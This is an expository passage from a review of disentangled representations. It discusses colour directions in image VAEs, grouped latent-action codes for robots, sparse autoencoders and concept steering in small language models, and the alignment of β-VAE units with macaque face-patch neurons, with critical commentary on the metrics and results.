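In October 2026, Santamaria and colleagues examined how five such VAEs, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2, represent colour. A unit here is one channel, and the test is a traversal that adds the same amount to the channel at every position. Colour needs no human labels because it can be measured in the decoded image. The researchers measured it in the CIELAB system, which describes a colour by its lightness and its positions between green and red and between blue and yellow.

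A single channel usually changed a mixture of these, and several channels often changed the colour in similar ways, so the code was neither modular nor compact for colour. The models with only three channels, described earlier, were the exception. But a singular value decomposition (a close relative of PCA) of the colour changes produced by all the channels recovered one direction for lightness and two for the opponent colours. Colour therefore has its own subspace, much as each hue occupied a pair of units in Galperin and Köthe's flows.

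Even the subspace only partly isolates colour. Small steps in it changed only the colour, but larger steps also altered edges and textures.

Santamaria and colleagues used the three directions to produce objects in an exact numerical colour. On one set of colours, the FLUX model succeeded in 5.86% of cases by itself, in 51.96% with an earlier method called NumColor and in 81.20% with their method. On another set NumColor did better, with 48.02% against 43.15%. Their method also replaces the colour code in the prompt with the nearest colour name, so the improvement isn't due to the directions alone. The results still show that a factor can be easy to control without having its own unit, once someone finds the right directions.

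### Latent actions for robots

A latent action model learns from videos with no record of what the robot or person was trying to do. It encodes the change between two frames and uses this code to predict the second frame from the first. *GDLAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the code into four groups of 32 numbers and trains the groups to differ from one another.

The labels were the recorded commands in 5,000 steps of robot data. Each command has seven factors, six for the movement of the robot's hand and one for its gripper. The new model scored 0.86 on Modularity, 0.68 on MIG and 0.88 on D. The best earlier model, MVP-LAM, scored 0.58, 0.37 and 0.60.

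The Modularity comparison is unfair. It pools the numbers in each group, but treats the whole code of every earlier model as one group. If a code carries equal information about all seven factors, a single group must score 0. Four groups that divide the factors among themselves without overlap score 0.875. Most of the difference in scores could therefore come just from having groups.

The average MIG of 0.68 is hard to reconcile with the paper's estimate that the entire code carries only 1.22 bits about the whole command. With 20 equally filled bins, a movement factor has an entropy of 4.3 bits. An average MIG of 0.68 then means that a single number in the code carries about 2.7 bits about a typical movement factor, even if the gripper's score is perfect. The 1.22-bit estimate comes from a different method and may be too low.

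Yang and colleagues also found that changing one group had little effect on the others, with an average leakage of 0.05. Leakage was 0.24 for MVP-LAM, which has no groups, so they split its code in half for the test. This shows that the groups are separate from each other, but not that each one controls a single kind of movement. They acknowledge that the groups need not match concepts people would recognise.

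### Sparse autoencoders

A language model represents each piece of text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. A single number in such a list often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, are an attempt to rewrite the activations in units that are easier to interpret. An SAE turns an activation vector h into a longer vector f and back again:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

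ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most units at zero for any input. Another type, the Top-K SAE, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.

Researchers hope that each SAE unit will stand for one concept, which is the definition in *β-VAE* with the language model's concepts as the factors. The sparsity term also encourages the units to line up with particular axes, because mixing two rarely active units produces two that are active more often. But a β-VAE for dSprites has ten units for five factors, while an SAE can have thousands of units for an unknown number of concepts. The SAE can easily spread one concept over many units, which is called feature splitting, so it may be modular without being compact.

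### Reading and steering concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this on sentences with four labelled factors: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (three values) and subject area (four values). They wrote a grammar that generated 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. They could also make two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often in training. They trained several types of SAE on the activations of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

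The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) was well below 1. Linear classifiers trained on the labels did much better than SAEs, except when the correlation between the two values was above 0.9. Chance matches probably inflated the MCC very little, because Mueller and colleagues used the training sentences to choose each unit and the test sentences to compute its correlation.

The DCI scores explain the low MCC. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for every type of SAE, but completeness was low. Most units followed only one concept, but each concept was spread over many units. A classifier usually stopped improving after about ten units.

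They then tested the same units by intervention. For each concept value, such as past tense, they took the unit most strongly correlated with it, set that unit to five times its highest training value and ran the rest of the language model. A classifier on the model's last layer measured the change in every concept. Selectivity is the change in the target value divided by the sum of the changes in all values of the other concepts. Independence compares the change in a value caused by its own unit with the changes caused by the units of other concepts. The table gives the averages for a training correlation of 0.1. A sparse shift autoencoder is an SAE trained on differences between the activations for two sentences.

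| Type of SAE | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Sparse shift | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

These scores have no upper limit, so they are easier to interpret with an example. A unit for past tense can affect nine values of the other three concepts. If its selectivity is 0.29, its average effect on those nine values is 38% as large as its effect on past tense. If its selectivity is 0.84, the average is 13% as large. A unit that affected everything equally would score 0.11. The units therefore affect their own concepts more than others, but most have considerable side effects.

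A unit in an SAE can follow one concept but change several, because the encoder determines when the unit is active and the decoder determines what happens when someone raises it. Training doesn't ensure that both correspond to the same concept. The first unit of the skewed code had a similar mismatch: it responded only to position, but raising it also changed the size. Mueller and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Dana Arad and others, who found that the units that detect a concept in the input are mostly not the ones that control it in the output.

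Each unit had side effects of its own, and these did not come from interactions between units. When Mueller and colleagues raised two units at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98.

The steering pushed units to five times their highest normal value, and smaller steps might be more selective. The test also covered only four concepts, in artificial sentences, and both language models are tiny by current standards. But simple sentences with perfect labels should make separation easier, so the failure is still informative. D was high even for units that could not control their concepts cleanly, so a high D does not guarantee clean control.

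### Other tests of sensitivity and invariance

SAEs also work on image models, where one can edit a picture to change a single attribute. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to change one labelled attribute at a time in photographs of birds, for example turning a solid belly into a striped one. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. In a second set of photographs, they removed one kind of object from each scene.

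They first matched each attribute to the SAE units whose activity best predicted it, using either one unit or up to three. Then they checked whether, after the edit, the units for "striped" switched on and those for "solid" switched off. The score would be 2 if both happened in every pair. It was close to 0 for an untrained SAE and for random activations, whereas some popular interpretability measures barely distinguished these from a trained SAE.

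Groups of up to three units matched the attributes better than single units, which is further evidence of splitting. Larger SAEs could also be misleading. With Top-K SAEs on the bird photographs, matching improved up to 2,048 units, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then dropped sharply.

The score measures only whether the right units respond. Klotz and colleagues tested invariance separately and found that units matched to unedited attributes stayed stable. Together, the two tests come close to what the definition in *β-VAE* requires, but they cover only labelled attributes.

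Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied the opposite failure in language models, where a unit does not activate even though its concept is present, in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. People usually interpret a unit by reading the texts that activate it, so they don't see the texts it misses. Tian and colleagues had a language model write new texts similar to the ones that activated a unit, then checked whether the unit activated on them. Human raters confirmed that the new texts resembled the old ones. Many units that seemed easy to interpret often failed to activate. In all seven types of SAE they tested, average sensitivity fell as the number of units grew.

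*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) looks at all the active units together. If each unit stood for one concept, a larger change in a sentence's meaning should switch more units on or off. In controlled edits, the number of units that changed did not match the size of the change in meaning as people judge it. The paper calls its evidence preliminary.

### Single neurons in macaques

The definition can also apply to brains, with neurons as the units. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) compares β-VAE units with 159 neurons in a region of the macaque brain that responds to faces. The neural recordings came from an earlier experiment in which two monkeys looked at 2,100 photographs of faces. The β-VAEs were trained on mirror images of the same photographs.

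The factors had no labels, so the researchers compared neurons directly with units. For each neuron, they fitted a Lasso regression to predict its firing rate from all the units of a model. The alignment score is high if the regression puts nearly all its weight on one unit. The score is essentially Eastwood and Williams's completeness, with neurons in place of factors.

The 51 β-VAEs had higher alignment than every alternative, including standard VAEs, PCA, ICA, a large face-recognition network and a hand-built model of faces. Their alignment was about as high as that of small groups of the neurons. When the researchers replaced the neurons with random weighted averages of neurons, alignment fell almost to the level of a random code. This control matters because many comparisons between models and brains measure only shared information, so they would give the same result for a rotated code.

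Across 400 β-VAEs, alignment correlated at 0.96 with Duan and colleagues' label-free measure of disentanglement. The researchers also reconstructed faces from neural activity. For 62 photographs not used in training, they predicted each of 12 units from a single neuron and passed the predictions to the decoder. Human judges found the faces comparable to those from a standard VAE, which needed 27 neurons.

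There are several reasons for caution. Higgins, Chang and colleagues point out that the score does not penalise a unit that predicts many neurons. It also cannot detect factors that the model lacks. If a neuron responds to both age and face width, but the model has a unit only for age, the neuron will look perfectly aligned. This could happen because the β-VAEs found only some of the ways faces vary. For about 90% of the neurons, no single β-VAE unit explained more than half as much variance as all 50 units of the hand-built model.

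The meaning of the units was not very clear either. When 300 people labeled them from 17 options, an average of 32% chose the most popular label for a unit, against 12% expected by chance. For one unit, only 11% did.

Higgins, Chang and colleagues conclude that the visual system may use a learning objective similar to disentangling. This is possible, but a resemblance between trained units and adult neurons does not show how the neurons came to respond this way. The resemblance is better evidence for the narrower claim that some face neurons respond along axes that a β-VAE also learns.

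*Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network* (Soulos and Isik, 2024) later used a disentangled face model to predict human brain scans. Human raters could interpret most of the model's units, and the units predicted the scans well. But each point in a scan combines the activity of many neurons, so the scans cannot show whether any single neuron follows one factor.
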